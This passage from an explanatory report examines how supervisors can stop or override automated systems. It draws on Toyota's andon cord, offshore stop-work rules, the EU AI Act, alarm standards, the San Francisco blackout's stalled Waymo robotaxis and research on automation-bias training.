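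The district promised more training, but that would help less than rules against disregarding cancellations. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* recommends that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that nobody override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. The committee represents the students, so it has an interest in showing that such safeguards were missing. Still, either rule would probably have kept the police away that evening.

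### Toyota's cord and its copies

For decades, factories have let ordinary workers stop expensive machinery. An assembly worker at Toyota who notices a defect or falls behind can pull a cord that summons a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work area.

Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and a false alarm usually requires only a short walk by a team leader. In a Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, Mishina (1992) reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

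In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a failed GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI, and rehired most of its old workforce. John Shook, who helped Toyota set up the venture, writes in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to give them the obligation to stop it. It also promised that a team leader would come to help within the worker's job cycle of about a minute.

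By Shook's account, the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best within a year, and absenteeism fell from 20% or more to about 2%. These gains can't all be credited to the cord, because Toyota changed the training, management and organisation of work at the same time. Shook also worked on the project he describes.

Copying only the cord achieved much less. Schifferes (2007) reported in *The triumph of lean production*, for BBC News, that workers at Georgetown pulled it 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. His figure for Toyota is far lower than Mishina's would imply for a whole plant, perhaps because he counted only the pulls that stopped the line. Even so, workers in a factory as large as Dearborn's must have noticed more than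 two problems a week.

GM had similar trouble when it tried to bring Toyota's methods to its plant in Van Nuys, California. Langfitt (2010) reported in the radio documentary *NUMMI* that managers' bonuses there depended on how many cars were built, regardless of defects. A worker who stopped the line would have reduced the manager's bonus.

In the invented school, Ms Okafor does the team leader's job. If she usually arrives within a few minutes, teachers will call her about small oddities, some of which will turn out to matter, but if she takes until the end of the lesson, they will learn to put up with the chatbot's mistakes. Schools could also copy the two stages of Toyota's system by giving teachers a way to ask for a second opinion while the lesson continues.

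### Why workers don't use stop-work authority

Oil and construction companies often tell every worker, including contractors, that they may stop a job they believe is unsafe. A federal rule adopted in 2013 makes this a legal requirement in American offshore oil fields. Everyone on board may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing. An employer could adopt most of these rules for AI.

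The hard part of giving supervisors authority to intervene is promising that they won't face reprisals. In March 2010, consultants surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, about safety. The national commission that investigated the rig's explosion reported that 46% of those surveyed felt some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The consultants still judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. Five weeks after the survey, the explosion killed 11 people. The survey shows that fear of reprisals can be common even on a rig with respectable safety scores, though it doesn't show that this fear caused the disaster.

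Workers also keep quiet for more ordinary reasons. In a large survey that Phillip Ragain and colleagues published in the trade magazine *Drilling Contractor* in 2011, employees said they had intervened in only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Their most common reason for not intervening was that the other person would become defensive or angry. That reason is easy to believe, but the exact figure deserves little weight because it relies on people's recollections and the researchers' firm sells training in how to intervene.

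On a building site, the person who sees the danger may work for a subcontractor, and stopping work can hold up several other firms. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, a title that explains much of the difficulty. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) question whether stopping is the choice workers usually face. A worker who is uneasy about a task may change the method or fetch different equipment without thinking of it as stopping.

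Counting formal stops will therefore miss much of what careful workers do. Supervisors of AI also seem to need options milder than a full stop. A teacher who can only leave the chatbot running or shut it down for the whole class will probably leave it running, but she might readily switch one pupil to easier questions if she could.

AI supervisors have one advantage over construction workers, who have to confront a colleague when they intervene. A supervisor who intervenes on a chatbot only faces an awkward conversation afterwards, with whoever chose the product.

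### Customer-service staff who can withdraw a product

Amazon adapted Toyota's cord for office workers. If customers keep reporting the same defect, a customer-service agent can remove the product from the website until the responsible team has fixed it. Marc Onetto, who used to run Amazon's operations and customer service, describes the rule in *When Toyota met e-commerce* (2014) and credits it with eliminating tens of thousands of defects a year.

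That number comes from a former executive writing about his own achievement, with no comparison group and no count of products that agents withdrew needlessly. The design is more useful than the number, because agents can act on repeated complaints without knowing why a table keeps arriving scratched. Lost sales then give the team that can fix the problem a reason to hurry. A school could let any teacher suspend a chatbot's geometry unit after three wrong explanations, and require the vendor to show what it had changed before the unit came back.

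### Polish caseworkers who almost never overruled

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A caseworker interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions, and the program calculated a profile. People in the third profile, those scored as furthest from finding work, qualified for very little of the usual support.

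Caseworkers could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Caseworkers' explanations included lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

A low override rate doesn't prove that caseworkers missed errors, because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. It may also understate how often they disagreed, because a caseworker who thought a profile was wrong could have entered a more helpful answer instead of recording an override. But it is hard to believe that 24 questions were enough to profile 994 in every thousand people correctly. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

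The Allegheny call workers overruled their computer far more often, even in the mandatory cases that they needed approval to close. The comparison is loose because they used a different tool for different decisions. Still, needing approval evidently doesn't stop people from overruling a computer if the organisation expects them to do it sometimes.

Polish caseworkers who changed the computer's profile became personally responsible for the result, while those who accepted it had little to explain if it proved wrong. An employer can reduce this imbalance by asking staff to explain why they accepted an output as well as why they changed one. For instance, staff could write one sentence about why they accepted the output in a random sample of cases. If they had to do this every time, they would soon start repeating the same sentence.

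### Blame falls on the nearest person

Accepting an output can also be risky for the supervisor. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

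One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was shut, because it showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. Many accounts nevertheless blamed operator error.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticised her inattention, but also found that Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk and overseeing its drivers, and had done too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

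She was at fault, and good oversight rules shouldn't excuse a supervisor who watches a screen instead of the road. But Uber had left her to do the task alone, even though decades of experiments had shown that people's attention drifts when a system nearly always works.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often this happens. Awad and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. People read about imaginary crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one had made a mistake, readers blamed that one more, but if both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. Judging an imaginary crash is very different from judging an employee at a disciplinary hearing, but the finding gives supervisors some reason to expect more of the blame when they and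 the AI both make mistakes.

For this reason, a no-penalty promise should also cover missed interventions if the supervisor lacked the information, time or controls to intervene. Sainsbury's attributed the East Dulwich mistake to human error. A manager in another branch could reasonably conclude that the company will blame staff whenever an alert leads to the wrong person. The easiest way to avoid that blame is to ignore alerts altogether.

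### The EU AI Act

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this. Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. Its original wording, in the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required vendors and employers to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as far as they could. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that they needn't guarantee any particular level in each person, but that in practice they should document their training programmes.

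Two other articles deal with high-risk systems. Article 14 requires vendors to build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. If a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, the same precaution as the second person in the shop's table. Some police and border uses are exempt.

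Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The employer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk. Lewis Silkin notes that the competence and training requirements of Article 26 still apply despite the weakening of Article 4.

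The 2026 regulation postponed these duties. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including some in education, employment and law enforcement, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that listed systems on the market before December 2027 are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A state school that buys a high-risk marking system in 2026 could therefore use it for several years before these duties apply.

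Even then, the Act doesn't specifically protect a supervisor from an employer who resents being interrupted. EU whistleblowing law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but a teacher who pauses a chatbot because it is confusing her pupils isn't reporting any breach.

### Platform workers and American federal agencies

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, which use software to assign work and sometimes to suspend people's accounts. Under Article 10, the staff who oversee that software must have the competence, training and authority to override its decisions. The company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing so. A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

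Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive generally binds a private company only through such a law. In a country that missed the deadline, an employee punished by a delivery app company for overriding an automated decision normally can't use Article 10 against the company in court.

A hospital or school could copy this protection into its staff handbook, because it does not depend on the work being done through a platform.

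In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The safeguards include adequate training for operators and suitable arrangements for human oversight and intervention. Agencies must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless a senior AI official grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind local bodies such as Baltimore County's schools and, unlike the platform directive, doesn't protect staff who override the AI.

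### Can the law require more than a signature?

Critics argue that duties like these mostly produce a person who rubber-stamps the system's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Worse, an agency can use the promise of human oversight to justify adopting a flawed tool, then blame the operator when it fails. Poland's job centres fit this description well, since caseworkers had the formal right to override that Article 14 requires but rarely used it.

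Green proposes keeping people in the process but requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. That is more demanding than Article 26, under which an employer could appoint a competent person, give them a certificate and never find out whether they catch anything. An inspector could check by asking about the last three times somebody stopped the system, including who restarted it and what happened to the person who stopped it.

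Courts can also examine whether the person who signed off on a decision really reviewed it. EU data-protection law restricts important decisions made entirely by computer. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases of several drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. In April 2023, years after the drivers lost their accounts, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown the reviewers' qualifications or what they had considered.

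## Stop controls, alerts and contact lines

A supervisor with full authority to intervene still needs a control that acts before the harm happens, leaves things in a tolerable condition and shows that it has taken effect. Supervisors also need alerts few enough to answer, and someone at the vendor who answers the phone when their own controls aren't enough. One evening in December 2025, stalled driverless taxis got in the way of San Francisco's emergency services, and one member of the services' staff spent 53 minutes on hold with the company that ran the taxis.

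### Six controls

The table sets out six controls that a supervisor may need, with the mildest first.

| Control | When it fits | How fast it acts | What state follows | How the supervisor can tell it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | One answer or alert is wrong and the rest seem fine | At once, if the output is still waiting for approval | The system keeps running and a person handles that case | The item leaves the queue with a "rejected" mark, a name and a time |
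| Undo | The output has taken effect, but someone can reverse it | Seconds for a deleted post, days for a bank payment | The earlier state, apart from whatever people have already seen or done | The post is back on the page, or the money is back in the account |
| Pause | Something looks wrong and the supervisor needs time to find out | Within seconds, or at the end of the current step | No new outputs, but earlier ones stay in place | A clock shows how long the pause has lasted, and nothing new appears |
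| Restrict | One function or place causes the trouble | At once for a setting, much longer if the vendor must change the software | The system runs within narrower limits | The system refuses a test request for the blocked function |
| Take over by hand | The task can't wait and the person can do it | As long as the person needs to reach the controls and understand the situation | The person is in charge and the system issues no commands | A clear "manual" signal, and a response to the person's own commands |
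| Full stop | The system is doing harm and a milder control would be too slow or has failed | At once, or after a controlled run-down | Nothing runs until an authorised person restarts it | A signal from the equipment itself, not from the button |

The last column is easy to get wrong. A screen that shows "Stopped" may mean only that someone sent the command, which is all the valve light at Three Mile Island showed. A teacher who presses Stop Class should check that the pupils' laptops have changed, because her own screen may be wrong.

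An undo control can't reverse every effect of an AI's action. Deleting a bad explanation of fractions doesn't correct what a pupil has already learned from it, so the teacher still has to talk to the pupil. Supervisors also need to know how long they have to undo an action. A shop manager who holds refunds until closing time, for example, can't cancel one the next morning.

Pausing can leave work half finished. Suppose the shop's refund agent has paid a customer but hasn't yet recorded the return when the manager presses pause. When the agent restarts, it might pay her again. The vendor has to decide whether a pause takes effect between steps or in the middle of one, and the manager needs a list of the jobs the pause interrupted.

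Restricting a system is often the best choice for someone who isn't sure. If a tutoring chatbot seems to be misreading handwriting, the teacher could switch off photo uploads and have pupils type their answers. If she is wrong, the class has lost very little.

Taking over is the only one of the six that requires skill at the task itself. It is also dangerous when the person believes the machine is no longer in control but it still is.

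### When stopping does harm

Stopping a system can cause harm, even though it feels cautious. Whether it does depends on the safe state, the condition the system enters when somebody stops it. Designers should choose this state so that stopping does not itself cause harm. For example, a lift that halts between floors is safe enough for most passengers, but not for one having a heart attack.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 halts the machine under power and then cuts the power. Category 2 halts the machine and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1, and the right choice depends on the machine. For example, a heavy saw blade may spin longer if the power is cut immediately than if the motor brakes it first. Under EU machinery law,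 an emergency stop must also not create additional risks, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

The same choice exists in software, though vendors rarely describe it this way. When a chatbot is stopped, it could vanish mid-sentence, or it could save the pupil's work and tell him to put up his hand. The second is usually better, especially if he has just typed that he is frightened to go home. A stopped moderation filter has two possible safe states. Either every post appears unchecked, or none appears until a person has read it. The first might suit a hobby forum, but a children's site would need the second and enough moderators to keep the wait tolerable.

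Cars are harder to stop safely because no single condition is safe everywhere on a road. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, so that a car stopped in a live traffic lane doesn't automatically qualify. In the usual classification of driving automation, a level 4 car can get itself to safety without human help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote advice in a way a human driver would not.

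Moving out of the way can be worse than staying put. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that behaviour.

A person at the scene can often see whether a driverless car should stay still or get out of the way. A firefighter therefore needs to be able to move the car as well as stop it, and a single red stop button on the roof would not allow both.

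### Alerts that people can keep up with

Most supervisors who aren't watching the system when it fails depend on an alert. People who run refineries and power stations learned decades ago that too many alerts are as bad as none. In July 1994, two operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that many of these alarms were unnecessary and buried the important ones.

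The process industries now follow written rules for alarms, chiefly the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191. These define an alarm as a signal to an operator that a condition requires a timely response. For each alarm, the designers write down the likely cause, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. If they can't name an action, the event is logged without sounding an alarm. An alert that a company sends to managers "for awareness" would not qualify as an alarm under these rules.

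The standard also gives target rates for each operator:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Very likely to be acceptable | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Most that an operator can manage | About 2 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in flood | Under about 1% |
| Share of alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

These are rules of thumb from control rooms, where responding to alarms is a large part of the operator's job. A teacher with a class to run can presumably handle fewer, and a classroom product could easily exceed these limits. If thirty pupils each set off a "stuck" alert every 20 minutes, the teacher receives 15 alerts in 10 minutes, which would count as a flood in a refinery. For the teacher to receive only one alert every 10 minutes, each pupil could set one off only once in five hours of use.

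The vendor can get closer to that by combining alerts (one message when six pupils give the same odd answer) and by waiting longer before it treats a silent pupil as stuck. Waiting longer means missing some pupils who need help, so the school should have a say in the setting. The remaining alerts need priorities, and each priority should call for a different action from the teacher. A high-priority alert might mean "go to this pupil now", and a low-priority one "look in on your next round". If half of a school's alerts are high priority, teachers can't tell which to answer first.

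Alarm standards also treat an alarm as having a status that can change. The operator's screen shows whether the alarm is active or cleared and whether anyone has acknowledged it. Text messages work badly for this because each phone keeps its own copy of the original warning and the cancellation arrives as a separate message, like the one the principal at Kenwood High School overlooked. A link to a live page would be safer. After a cancellation, the page would replace the picture with the word "Cancelled", the time, and the name of the person who cancelled the alarm.

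Another feature worth copying from control rooms is "shelving", which lets operators silence a nuisance alarm for a limited period. The alarm stays on a visible list while it is silenced, then returns automatically. If a shop's cameras keep matching an innocent regular customer to the same watchlist photo, the manager could shelve that entry until closing time while head office decides whether to remove it. This is safer than letting repeated false alerts teach staff to ignore the alerts on their phones.

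### What police and firefighters receive

Police officers and firefighters end up supervising driverless cars only because they meet them on the road. A school can cancel the contract for a chatbot it chose, but a fire department has no contract with a robotaxi company. State agencies regulate Waymo and its competitors. Bilal Mahmood, a member of San Francisco's legislature, complained at a hearing in March 2026 that the city cannot, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

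Vendors therefore give responders mostly what the state requires. The main document is the first responder interaction plan. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, explains that under California's rules the plan must tell responders how to deal with the car in emergencies and traffic stops, including how to remove it from the road. Manufacturers must also support training and provide a telephone line for responders and a way to override the car by hand.

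To override a self-driving car, responders need a way to control it and have to know whether the software is still driving. *SB 1246*, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, describes a system that would let responders, tow operators and other trained people safely disable a car, put it into neutral to move it, or turn it off. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which justified the department's draft rules, redefined "autonomous mode" to mean that the driving system is performing the task of driving. The department gave the safety of responders who have to handle the car as a particular reason for the change.

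In a blog post after the December blackout, Waymo said that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders. Some of them may have forgotten how to approach one of its cars, and the figure doesn't measure how quickly they can reach the company.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But before going, a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

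Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their normal number and answers slowed, so some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot. Its cars had meanwhile crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without trouble, according to a company statement that Smith quotes.

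KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and, in at least one case, waited 53 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie reached a Waymo executive almost immediately through his own contacts, but a fire crew at a junction can't count on that kind of access.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a deputy fire chief describing a car that encroached on an emergency scene, inside an area it was supposed to avoid. A firefighter had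 to stop working to deal with it.

Accounts of the evening use several figures that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged there as needing outside help |
| Over 60 | Cars that somebody retrieved by hand, including some parked out of the way of traffic |
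| 2 | Cars that Waymo knows first responders moved |

SFCTA reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there and some stopped more than once. Waymo says the total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

The city's "more than 60" counts every retrieval by hand, whoever did it, while Waymo's "two" counts only those by police, firefighters and other responders, so these figures are also compatible. SFCTA gives both, with "at least" in front of each. Waymo's figure still conflicts somewhat with the account of Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management. She said that responders had to move many of the cars and had become "a default roadside assistance". Crews may well have moved cars during the blackout without reporting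 it, so two is best read as a minimum.

### Why nobody answered

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars also slowed answers on the responders' hotline. The same event prompted the fire department's call and kept Waymo's staff busy, so a contact line that works on ordinary days can fail in an emergency, when people need it.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each send a request every 12 minutes, and an assistant needs one minute to answer. About 67 requests then arrive each minute, and 70 assistants, about as many as Waymo has on duty, can just handle them. If each car instead sends a request every 10 minutes, a 20% increase, 80 arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits more than eight minutes, which is too long for the answer to be useful.

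Delays get worse in traffic because a waiting car blocks others, which may then need help too. Smith noticed robotaxis obstructing other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. He suspects that robotaxi companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and points out that clearing a jam may require freeing certain cars first. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival could spend ten minutes on cars that are still blocked by others.

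Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark lights. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there have less need to ask for confirmation. This seems the most promising of its measures, since it removes requests instead of answering them faster, but it could also remove a useful check if some of those confirmations were preventing crashes. SFCTA also lists more training for the hotline's dispatchers and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. KTVU reports that Waymo will update its training for responders.

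Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is enough. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators the company has relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. A city that wanted to protect itself would ask for a hotline whose staff don't also respond to the cars, and a second way to reach the company, such as a named incident manager with a direct number.

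Better training for firefighters would have done little about the 53 minutes. A crew that knows the override can move a car without calling anyone, which helps when an ambulance is waiting behind it. But moving each car takes firefighters away from the emergency, and no fire department has enough crews to move hundreds of cars across the affected area. SFCTA reports that city officials and Waymo agree the present arrangement relies too heavily on first responders.

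### California's rules on driverless cars

California had passed a law on this, AB 1777, in 2024, but its requirements took effect only on 1 July 2026, after the blackout. *California AB 1777* (Khorrami Martinez, 2026) summarises them. The maker of a fully driverless car must keep a dedicated line for emergency services, which a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must have a two-way voice device, and the responder must be able to speak to someone who can immobilise the car, move it or direct it.

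The last of these requirements is as important as the 30-second limit. If the person who answered the call then had to wait in the same queue as the cars, the ambulance would still be stuck, even though the call was answered on time.

The California DMV adopted detailed regulations for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must update their interaction plans every year, give responders access to manual override systems and meet new training requirements. Remote assistants need training too. The police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

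Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies to that instruction, not to clearing the zone. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department changed its definition to match the wording of AB 1777 after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. A car stuck in traffic can receive the instruction on time and still be in the zone half an hour later, so the officer in charge of a fire shouldn't plan on a clear street when the two minutes are up, even though the company risks restrictions on its permit if its cars violate the zone.

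SB 1246, the bill with the override system, addresses that gap by setting deadlines for moving an obstructing car. A company would have to do so within 5 minutes of detecting the obstruction if the car could still drive, and within 30 minutes if it needed a technician or a tow truck. Even 5 minutes is long for a crew with a patient on board, so the override would still matter.

Other authorities have also become frustrated with robotaxi companies. Texas now requires emergency response plans from them after their cars blocked responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In San Francisco, a city legislator wants to fine companies whose cars get in the way, as ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports. One advantage of fines over detailed rules is that the company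 has to work out how to keep its cars clear.

### Cars that did not stay stopped

A police officer can signal a car to stop with a raised hand, without calling a hotline. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they could stop for an officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, apparently the company's whole fleet.

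Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

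Factory emergency stops avoid this fault by latching. Once someone presses the button, it stays in, and the machine can't start again until a person releases it. A hand signal could work similarly if the car held still until the officer waved it on. But officers get called away, and a car left waiting for a second signal becomes another obstruction. The software would therefore also need a way to request release from a remote assistant, and that request would go into the queue.

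Making a car easier to stop also makes it easier to misuse. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. It seems reasonable for a car to accept a stop signal from almost anybody, because a needless stop usually does little harm, but an instruction to drive through a red light deserves more suspicion.

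An earlier recall involved a similar failure. Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, then set off again before the lights went out. According to recall documents published by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the software could calculate that the car was impeding the bus and should move out of the way, so two sensible rules together cancelled the stop. The fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Waymo issued a fix late that year, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations came after it.

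The second November recall is an example of restricting a system before anyone knows how to repair it. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) had already recorded a recall of 3,871 Waymo cars in June. Rivers counts eleven further incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In another case, a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

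The restriction prevents some trips that would have gone fine, but it let the cars keep running on ordinary streets. Taking every car off the road would have been simpler to enforce, but it might have led to more serious injuries if Waymo is right that its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers do.

Police officers could not have corrected any of these faults. A good course would teach them to signal more clearly and to stand where the cameras can see them. But the officer in the collision had already directed the car successfully, and training cannot fix a control that stops working when a van drives past or a hotline that nobody answers. If the vendor offers supervisors another course after such a failure, the employer should ask what has changed in the product.

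An employer can find some of these faults before they matter. A school could press Stop Class during an ordinary lesson, have someone time how long it takes for activity to stop on every laptop, and wait ten minutes to see whether any resumes. It could call the vendor's number at nine on a Monday morning, when many other schools are calling too. It should repeat both tests after each software update, because an update introduced Waymo's problem with school buses.

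## Training supervisors to intervene

A stop button helps only if someone recognises when to press it, and researchers seem to disagree about whether training can teach this. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Yet Manzey's laboratory in Berlin had already found that people check a machine more carefully after they have seen it fail during training.

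Both findings can be true, because training can make an error less common without preventing it entirely. Most employers would be glad to have training that cut the share of people making an error from 20% to 5%. In the Berlin experiments, training that told people a system fails worked much less well than training that let them watch it fail, and watching it fail protected them mainly against the same kind of failure.

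### Practice with a system that fails

In the experiments, people managed a simulated spacecraft's air supply. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. It could fail by staying silent or by naming the wrong fault. People could check it against gauges, but each reading appeared only after a click and vanished ten seconds later. They also had two other small jobs to do at the same time.

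*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes an early version of this training, in which one group saw the aid give wrong diagnoses while a control group was only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the aid reported no fault, they looked at the gauges no more often than the control group did, so they were no better placed to notice a fault it had missed.

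Bahner and colleagues then tested the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault, with 24 engineering students. The students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On a second day, they all heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In the practice runs that followed, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students, and an experimenter told those students after each run how well they had spotted faults. The aid worked perfectly for the other half.

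In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the air supply reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. The advantage of training is that the first failure happens during a practice session, where it harms no pupil or shopper.

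At the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had practised with missed faults did no better than the rest. Another laboratory later tested 45 people a week after training and also found that those who had practised with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis.

### The first failure and the second

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report a larger experiment on what happens when a system has already failed once on the job. They had 88 engineering students use the aid for either half an hour or two hours. The aid gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, and gave half of them one at the very beginning as well.

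When the aid failed at the end, nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. It made no clear difference whether the aid had been right five or twenty times between the failures.

An early failure also affected students' behavior for longer than it affected their trust. Students who saw one trusted the aid much less at first, and their trust slowly rose again as the aid kept working, but the amount they checked hardly changed. Over the two hours, they looked at 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure.

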